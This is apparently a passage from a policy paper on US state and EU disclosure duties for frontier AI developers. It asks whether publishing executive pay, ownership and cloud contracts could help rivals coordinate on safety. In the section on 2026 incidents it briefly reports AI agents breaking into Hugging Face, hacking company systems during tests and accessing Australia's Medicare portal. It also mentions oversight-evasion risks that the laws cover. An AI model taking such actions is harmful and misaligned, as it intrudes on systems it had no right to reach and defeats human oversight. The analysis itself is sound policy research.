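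| EU code: framework and model reports | Conduct | European AI Office; some public summaries | Model report before the model goes on the market | External evaluators and the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code: serious incidents | Conduct | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Follow-up reports with a root-cause analysis | As above |

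Ten of the eleven rows concern conduct, one concerns an arrangement and none concerns incentives. A few of the conduct duties come close to covering arrangements. SB 53 requires developers to describe in their framework the internal governance practices that ensure they carry it out. A developer could explain there that executives lose their bonuses if they skip a safety test, but it doesn't have to. Developers must also summarise in a model report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to disclose what they paid them.

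SB 53's whistleblower rules have the same gap. They protect risk staff who report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the transparency law. An unusually large launch bonus by itself is neither. An employee who revealed such a bonus would have a stronger claim to protection if the developer had lied about it in its framework.

Securities disclosure rules on pay, such as Item 402(s), mainly address harm to investors. SB 53 covers deaths, injuries and property damage, but not pay, and it states that a fall in share value does not count as damage. A publicly traded developer will therefore explain its pay to one authority and its catastrophic risks to another, but it does not have to tell either one whether the pay makes those risks worse for the public.

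### New York's ownership statement

From 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If it is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported facts change materially.

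Registration requires a statement of ownership, but this reveals little about incentives. The statement would omit an investor with 4% of the shares and a contractual right to block a delay. It would name an investor with 20%, but would not describe that investor's contractual rights. The duty also becomes weaker when a developer goes public, since large listed companies seldom have an owner with half the shares. Federal securities law partly fills this gap by making listed companies name holders of more than 5% of their voting shares.

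The state office could make the statement more useful by asking for more. The act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can write rules. The office might be able to ask, without a new law, what share of executive pay depends on launches. But the wording also allows a narrower reading. A developer could object that the act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and that the office may not add something so different.

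Rivals may not be able to read the ownership statement, because developers file it with the office instead of publishing it. But the clause that exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests does not mention ownership statements.

### Europe's rule on incentives for risk staff

The EU code deals with incentives more directly. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires signatories to keep risk-management staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. It does not require signatories to show these incentives to rivals.

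The code's rule also covers the people who assess the risk but not those who decide on the release. A developer could pay its risk staff a flat salary while offering its chief executive a bonus for launching by June. The risk staff would have no financial reason to understate the danger, but the chief executive would have a financial reason to overrule them. A regulator that can only require disclosure could not impose the code's rule, but it could make developers publish how they pay both groups.

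### What rivals learn, and when

Rivals can coordinate only if they have the information before they choose. Of the duties in the table, only the published framework clearly provides it before both their training and release decisions.

A framework stays on the developer's website, so a rival can read it before starting a training run. If the developer promises in it to hold back any model that fails a certain test, the rival has some reason to believe the promise, because SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes the framework a modest version of the commitment device that Laufer and colleagues describe. But developers write their own frameworks, and the threat of a fine gives them a reason to promise less or use vague language.

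The developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. Suppose it loosens a safety threshold on March 1 and releases a model on March 10. It might not have to publish the new framework until March 31. An attentive rival might notice the change from the risk assessment summary in the model report, but that report is due by March 10, so possibly only on the day of release. Requiring developers to publish changes before they take effect would solve this problem.

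A developer must publish a model report before or when it releases the model. By then it has finished training the model, and rivals have probably committed computing power to their own. Rivals can still use the report to decide how long to test their models before release. The duty applies only when the developer makes a model available to others, so a model used only in-house never requires a report.

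California and New York both count a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a large enough model, but neither state requires the company to announce the training run or tell rivals that it has started. New York requires a developer to have an ownership statement in place before developing a model in the state, which is earlier than any model report is due, but the statement doesn't cover safety.

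Rivals learn about each other's incidents late and without names. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish aggregated, anonymised information about incidents every year from January 1, 2027, and New York's office must do so from January 1, 2028. An incident in California in February 2027 might not enter the public statistics until January 2028. In Europe, developers report incidents to the AI Office, within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and within 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The code requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so rivals may see little of those either.

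The state laws partly cover foreign rivals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that SB 53 is not explicitly limited to companies based in California, while New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws reach effectively every major frontier developer in the world. A foreign developer that kept its models out of all three states could still read its rivals' frameworks without publishing its own. Such one-sided disclosure did no worse than secrecy in the two-developer example, but it might do worse in a market where one developer has a head start.

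### Public frameworks and confidential summaries

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage the risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it. Developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of what these assessments found, but they don't have to publish the findings.

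Few officials may see the summaries, even within government. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law. The clause that lets the office send reports to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies mentions incident reports and employee reports, but not these summaries. The annual public report covers only incidents. A summary could therefore show that a developer's internal models had become much more dangerous without changing any rival's expectations.

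New York's version is better suited to coordination. Its office may share summaries with other government bodies, and its annual report may include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, as long as this doesn't expose trade secrets or endanger security. The office could read the summaries in confidence and then announce, for example, that every large developer had tested its internal models for attempts to evade oversight. Each developer would then know that its rivals had run these tests, without seeing their technical details.

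Such an announcement would be slow if it came only once a year. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, developers must file their summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless they agree on another schedule. A developer that completed an assessment on January 2 could therefore wait until April 30 to report it, and the office might not mention it publicly until the following January.

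California gives developers more control over the filing schedule than New York does. Developers in California may replace quarterly filing with any "reasonable" schedule by notifying the office in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to the change. New York's arrangement is also easier for rivals to interpret, because rivals who know the filing dates can tell how old the information behind an announcement might be.

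### Penalties, audits and enforcement

SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, the figure used in the earlier example of a developer with a secret worth $2 million. A company with annual revenue just above $500 million takes in that much in about 18 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic model reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

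In New York, a large developer could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or up to $13 million for five violations. Daily penalties for failing to file an ownership statement would total $365,000 after a year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the Illinois bill, lists the state's attorney general and emergency management agency as the bill's enforcers. Private parties cannot sue under either law.

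European fines can be far larger. A developer with worldwide turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million. The European Commission can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which a disclosure-only regulator cannot do. A rival therefore has more reason to trust that a developer is complying in Europe, although the rival may see less of the evidence.

Illinois will be the first of the three states to require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers must have audits and a framework starting January 1, 2028. The requirements to disclose information to the state and protect whistleblowers begin a year earlier, so in 2027 developers will have to make some disclosures but will not yet need independent audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a centre at Binghamton University will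 evaluate advanced AI systems and help New York's state office review developers' frameworks.

The enforcement record is short. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the Commission was due to begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for these models in August, and New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until 2027. New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. The Paypers reports that the state may take action against developers that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

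California's first annual reports, due from January 1, 2027, will summarise incidents and employees' complaints. A low number of incidents could mean that developers were careful, that few events met the narrow legal definition, or that developers did not report the ones that did. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so the theft of a dangerous model could go unreported until someone was hurt.

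*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes California's SB 53 as a law under which government trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, but has the means to verify their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step but says California should build up its capacity for evaluation, obtain enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also stresses early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports.

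Singer and colleagues judge the law mainly by the evidence it gives policymakers, rather than by whether it leads rivals to spend more on safety. Their report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Disclosing these moves gives readers information about the writers' possible incentives, though the moves don't make the report's conclusions wrong. SB 53 does not require developers' executives to disclose this kind of information.

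The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, also supports the states' general approach. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, and it says transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. That argument works best for a framework, which a developer can update as its models change, and it does not depend on rivals learning about each other's incentives.

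### Proposals for further duties

No general federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against a company that misrepresents its products' safety. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if it hasn't harmed customers, investors or anyone's data.

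Several Senate proposals would narrow this gap. One would make developers report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers were taking precautions. In *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026), Gold reports on a bill that Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford presented on September 24, 2026. It would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. On November 18, California's governor was still describing the federal government as leaving AI companies to police themselves, which suggests that no such bill had become law.

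In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes it as a way to give the federal government a closer look at this work while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers. The framework is not a bill.

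This kind of information would be conduct disclosure, but it could also reveal how fast a developer is advancing. If only the government received it, officials could look for danger without telling rivals how close the race was. Requiring developers to publish it could make safety better or worse, as in the race models.

California may go beyond disclosure. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on November 18 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing, order emergency shutdowns and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom has already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors and standards for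 their independence. The registry would be a natural place to publish auditors' financial ties to developers.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits what American governments can make companies say. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to warn clients that they might still owe court costs. Governments can generally require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. Some appeals courts have also accepted other purposes, such as protecting health.

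Courts are more suspicious when a company has to express a judgement. In a case that ended in 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down part of an SEC rule that made companies say their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. The court objected that this made companies condemn their own products. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies explain how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

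In November 2025, while an appeal was pending, the Ninth Circuit blocked a Californian law requiring companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but it did not block another requiring them to publish emissions figures. The court gave no reasons, so this is weak evidence of how it would rule on AI laws, though it is consistent with the distinction between facts and judgements.

By that distinction, a duty to disclose incentives could be easier to defend than some existing conduct duties. The percentage of a chief executive's bonus that depends on a release date is a fact, whereas the assessments of catastrophic risk that SB 53 already makes developers summarise are partly opinion. A law that made a developer declare its own pay plan dangerous would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge than one that made it publish the plan's terms. Regulators therefore have a legal reason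 to ask for facts, as well as the practical reason that companies rarely admit a material risk under Item 402(s).

A developer could still argue that *Zauderer* does not apply, because a filing about bonuses does not advertise a service and would mainly serve to influence rivals, not to protect customers from deception. A state would need to explain how coordination between developers protects the public, and the evidence for this is still mostly theoretical. If a court applied a stricter test, the state might also have to show why confidential reporting would not be enough.

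### Trade secrets and federal preemption

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original text for five years. Readers can then usually see that something is missing, so they can distrust a redaction more easily than complete silence. If the same rules applied to incentives, a developer might redact a technical milestone from a bonus plan but would find it harder to justify redacting the size of the bonus.

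The Constitution gives trade secrets some protection too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's confidential pesticide data could be property. The government might owe compensation if it published data it had promised to keep secret, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing publication was possible. A regulator that wants to publish incentives should therefore announce this before developers file, because it might have to compensate them if it collected contracts under a promise of confidentiality and later disclosed them to rivals.

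In December 2025, xAI sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, claiming that it compelled speech and took trade secrets without compensation. Disclosing bonuses would be less likely to reveal how a model works, but investor agreements and cloud contracts can contain prices and technical plans that a developer would fight to keep secret.

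Federal law can also override state law (preemption). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But invalidating a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order cannot do it alone. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

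California and New York each let a state agency accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal standard is at least as strict. New York would still receive copies of the reports. Congress could instead pass a weaker law that displaced all the state duties. Publicly traded developers would still have to disclose executive pay under federal securities law, but privately held ones might have no duty to publish a safety framework or tell any American authority who owns them.

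## What AI developers have revealed, and what followed

The frontier AI laws are too new to show how developers respond to them. But before these laws took effect, AI companies were already disclosing information in stock-market filings, answers to researchers, responses to FTC orders and public promises.

### Warnings to investors

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems go on to cause. They collected 9,001 incidents dated January 2016 to September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in at least one incident. They sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or weak security. AI models did most of the sorting, and the main model's labels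 closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from the filings.

For 1,901 incidents, the company had filings from both before and after the event, so Allmendinger and colleagues could check whether it had already warned about that type of risk and whether it did so in its next filing.

| | Warned at the next filing | Did not warn at the next filing |
|---|---|---|
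| Had warned before the incident | 845 | 7 |
| Had not warned before the incident | 99 | 950 |

In half of the cases, therefore, companies never mentioned the relevant type of risk. This count is generous to them, because a single vague sentence qualifies as a mention. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as a warning about a chatbot that makes things up.

The share of the companies that had warned of any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 46% by the end of 2024 and 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Companies' own accidents explain little of this increase. Companies began to disclose a new type of risk on 972 occasions, but only 6% of these first disclosures came within the 12 months after an incident of that type at the same company. More than a quarter came in the first quarter of 2024 alone. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies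 were reacting together to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They can't tell whether companies also learned from each other's accidents, because a similar incident had nearly always happened somewhere else in the previous year.

An incident also didn't usually lead a company to add to a warning it had already published. In 746 of the 845 cases in the table's first cell, the company left the passage as it was or reworded it without adding anything about that type of risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

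When every company adds a warning at about the same time, rivals learn almost nothing from it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite similar research on cybersecurity, which found that companies' warnings were related to later breaches until SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to add warnings regardless of their exposure. If AI developers had to describe risky incentives in general terms, their disclosures would probably become similarly uninformative, as those under Item 402(s) did.

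The study also found that companies are more likely to disclose harms that can cost them money. They disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack. They did so for only 2% of incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Hardly anyone can sue over a less informed public in the way an injured driver can sue Tesla. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that fines could make such harms matter to investors, but a regulator that can only require disclosure cannot impose fines.

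These results leave out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The study measures what companies wrote, so it doesn't show whether those that warned investors became safer.

### A transparency index that leaves out incentives

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies, including private developers, on 100 indicators of what they publish about their models and practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

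Some of the fall reflects a harder test. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), explains that the researchers raised the standard for several indicators. They also added four companies, which averaged only 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

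None of the 100 indicators covers executive pay, equity, investor rights or control of the board. The closest ones cover an organisation chart of the staff who build and deploy the model, an oversight mechanism and protection for whistleblowers. Another covers who supplies a developer's computing power, but not how much the developer has promised to buy. A company could therefore score 100 without revealing whether its chief executive earns a bonus for an early launch. The gap is surprising because Wan and colleagues themselves argue that companies' incentives shape how AI develops.

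The index is still useful evidence about voluntary disclosure. In 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to submit reports, each company published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of this disclosure didn't last. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. If so, the pressure to publish ends well before companies reach the full disclosure that the unravelling argument predicts.

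### What the FTC learned about cloud contracts

The FTC has already examined AI developers' arrangements using only its power to demand information. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions about their organisation, management and relations with other companies, even without a particular enforcement case in mind. In January 2024, it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet. The companies supplied information until September, and the FTC published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) the following January.

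Its staff found that the cloud companies held significant equity in the developers and rights to a share of their revenue. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it could use or resell the infrastructure it was building if the developer ran out of money.

Some terms affected the timing of releases. At least one contract gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one effectively stopped the developer from launching a new model on its own service before making it available on its partner's cloud. The developer therefore couldn't try the model first on its own service, where it could monitor customers more closely. If it delayed the launch for more testing, its partner would lose sales too, so the partner would have a reason to press for an early release,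 although its stake in the developer would also lose value if the model caused a disaster.

Only FTC staff saw the full terms. The published version has many redactions, and it often attributes a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic accepted the restriction on launches. The two developers can work out more than the public can, because there are only three contracts and each developer knows what it signed. If OpenAI knew that its own contract had no such term, it could infer that Anthropic had accepted one.

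Microsoft gave up its seat as a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board in July 2024, before the FTC published its findings. Reuters reported at the time that Microsoft did so to ward off antitrust scrutiny. The FTC's confidential inquiry may therefore have contributed to the change, but British and European authorities were also examining the partnership, so the change can't be attributed to the FTC alone.

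The developers' spending commitments grew greatly after publication. The later figures below come from the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 and from press accounts of Anthropic's S-1.

| Partnership | Investment by January 2025 | Cloud commitment reported then | Later cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | $250 billion |
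| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | $110 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | $111 billion |

Publication didn't stop developers from making themselves more dependent on their suppliers. Because demand for AI grew so fast over the same period, their commitments might have been even larger without publication, or they might have been the same.

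The commissioners disagreed about what the agency should have said. In the FTC press release, then-chair Lina Khan warned that such partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) explained that he voted to publish the terms because Congress and the public deserved to understand them. But he objected to the section on possible effects, which he considered speculation from a quick study of only three partnerships. When a regulator reads contracts in confidence and publishes only its conclusions, rivals will find it hard to rely on those conclusions if the regulator's own members dispute them.

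The FTC's questions concerned competition, and their published summary doesn't mention executive bonuses or the power to delay a release. The words "organization" and "management" in Section 6(b) might be broad enough for the agency to ask about both.

### Company structures and share sales

When the FTC published its findings, its staff knew of no public disclosure of the nature of Microsoft's ownership stake in OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, which capped what investors could earn. Microsoft's cap was reportedly $92 billion.

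OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public mission as well as its shareholders, and investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. OpenAI announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

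Rivals could now see that Microsoft would keep gaining as OpenAI became more valuable, however large OpenAI's profits were. But the foundation's wealth also depended on OpenAI's share price. The ownership percentages don't show whether this could make the foundation keener on growth or more worried about a disaster that would wipe out its shares.

The restructuring also lets a committee of the foundation make OpenAI halt a model's release, and it requires the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. OpenAI accepted these conditions in negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities and could have challenged the restructuring in court. A regulator that could only ask for information would have had much less leverage.

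Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. A rival might take this as evidence that Anthropic's board could delay a model even if investors objected. FTC staff also cited reports that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. But Anthropic also disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and an investor without votes may still have influence through its contracts.

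Anthropic's S-1 also disclosed the co-founders' voting power, Dario Amodei's pay and the size of the company's cloud commitments. It is the fullest public account of a frontier developer's incentives so far, but it appeared only in late October 2026, so rivals have had little time to respond. Any change in their safety budgets might not be visible for a year or more.

Share sales will also leave gaps in disclosure. American listed companies must publish individual pay only for their chief executive, finance chief and three other highest-paid executive officers. The head of an AI laboratory inside a company such as Alphabet or Meta may not be one of them. Alphabet has filed pay reports for decades, but they contain little about what the people running Google DeepMind gain from a launch.

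### A conditional pause and a matched pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

If Anthropic is six months ahead and pauses for two, it resumes with a four-month lead, but if it is only one month ahead, it resumes in second place. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race can be only as safe as its lead allows.

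It is less like an assurance game, in which a developer would pause even without a lead if it expected the others to pause too. The February policy alone doesn't show which game Anthropic was playing, because a developer with no lead and rivals that keep going would carry on in either an assurance game or a dilemma. The two games differ when all the rivals visibly stop. On thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic would then stop too, which fits an assurance game.

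Rivals learned from the policy in advance how Anthropic would behave, but this may not have encouraged them to slow down. A developer close behind Anthropic now knew that Anthropic would probably not pause. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would pause at a time, because only one can have a significant lead, and in a close race none would pause. By contrast, if each developer promised to pause if all the others did, they could stop together.

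Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, discusses a related Anthropic provision, which allows weaker safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous capability threshold without them. He welcomes the conditional form because it shows others how the company will react, but points out that the condition only loosens the company's commitments. It would help coordination more if Anthropic also promised to strengthen its safeguards when a rival did.

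Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments file "if-then" plans before a crisis. Each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry would compare the plans to find gaps, such as several developers all waiting for a lead that only one of them could have. It could also require deposits that organisations would lose if they failed to act. A disclosure-only regulator could run the registry but would need another authority to take the deposits.

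Mengesha cites laboratory games about climate change, in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know exactly how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate, because each doubts that the others will do their part. Developers face the same difficulty, since nobody knows how much safety work a given model requires. Publishing incentives would not remove that uncertainty. Mengesha also expects developers to resist precise plans, because vagueness gives them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

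In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said that it would match the pledge. This looks more like an assurance game, because OpenAI might have been reluctant to go first but followed once Anthropic had publicly committed. The sequence resembles the version of the two-developer example in which one developer moves while the other watches.

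But OpenAI had other reasons to agree. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the FTC had begun an investigation over the summer. Letting in evaluators might reassure customers or persuade politicians that new laws were unnecessary. Being the developer that refused would also have been awkward. Any of these reasons could have led OpenAI to make the promise even if it believed that Anthropic would break its own.

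The pledge also demanded less of developers than a pause would. The earlier outside assessments at the two companies lasted three weeks at most, so even a developer that would never give up a month of sales could accept one. Matching this pledge is therefore weak evidence that developers would match a more demanding one. Anthropic's own behaviour is consistent with this, since it offered evaluators without waiting for anyone, but its willingness to slow down depends on its rivals.

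The evidence for an assurance game would be stronger if OpenAI had dropped earlier plans to refuse evaluators, or if one company withdrew its evaluators after the other failed to admit any. The evaluators may still be valuable if they can tell each developer whether its rival is keeping to an agreed pace, the role Fudenberg and Koh suggest for them.

Neither company revealed its executives' pay as part of the exchange. Anthropic's draft S-1 was still confidential when the company made its pledge, and OpenAI responded to a public promise, not a contract. Developers can evidently match each other's commitments without seeing each other's bonus plans, at least when the commitment requires little of them.

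### Incidents and the Medicare portal

Developers revealed some of their failures during 2026. As Merken and Scarcella report, OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic reported that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Outside researchers then identified further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents. Voluntary disclosure was therefore incomplete, or at least came later than the researchers' findings.

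OpenAI also delayed telling Australia that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The operator of such a portal can check its records and fix the security flaw only after learning of the problem. American state laws would not have guaranteed Australia an earlier warning, because most incident reports under those laws go to state offices.

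A developer may delay disclosure for a good reason, such as finding out what its agent did before alarming a foreign government, or just to avoid bad publicity. Outsiders cannot tell which from the delay alone. Information about incentives could help. For example, if an executive's bonus depended on closing a large government contract that month, readers would have more reason to be suspicious. But such information would be a poor substitute for a deadline, because the Australian authorities needed to know about the access itself, not anyone's motives.

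In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it also wanted marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before, claiming that it had broken consumer protection laws.

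By then the FTC's chair was Andrew Ferguson, who had backed publication of the cloud contracts in 2025. The new demands, as described in the press, concern conduct and public claims. They don't appear to cover what anyone stood to gain from releasing a model early.

Disclosing conduct can therefore bring in authorities with stronger powers, which is one way a disclosure-only regulator might have an effect. But this may also make developers more reluctant to volunteer the next incident, since a company that reports a failure risks a subpoena even when staying silent may have been legal. Requiring companies to report failures would reduce this disadvantage.

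### The missing comparison group

To tell whether any of these disclosures raised safety investment, researchers would need to know what developers would have done without them. The mine-safety study had a comparison group for this purpose, but nothing similar exists here, because all the leading developers were exposed to the same incidents that summer and could read Anthropic's pledge.

That second problem is built into disclosing incentives. If a filing works by changing what every rival expects, it affects all of them at once and leaves no unaffected competitor for comparison. Researchers could compare Anthropic before and after its share sale with a developer that is still private. This might show how publication changes the company that publishes, but not how it changes rivals, because the private developer can read the S-1 too.

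The timing of decisions can partly show whether the filing caused rivals to change their plans. Some rivals' safety budgets and release dates were already fixed when the S-1 appeared in October, while others were still open. If developers changed only the plans that were still open, the filing would be a more likely cause. However, there are so few developers and releases that one unusual model could create or hide this pattern.

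Developers also tend to disclose when they are in trouble. Suppose a developer has three serious incidents in a year instead of its usual one, and then promises more openness. If it returns to one incident the next year, the promise may appear to have worked even if it had no effect. The FTC also picked the three largest known partnerships rather than a random sample, and these were among the most likely to keep growing.

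No public record shows what each developer spends on safety per year. The Transparency Index has an indicator that could help, covering how a developer divides its computing power among the teams that build and release a model. If developers published that division every year, including the share for safety work, researchers could check whether the share rose after a rival revealed a safety bonus. At present they have to rely on pledges, incident counts and release dates. Release dates are hard to interpret because a developer could delay a model to test it more carefully or because it had run short of chips.
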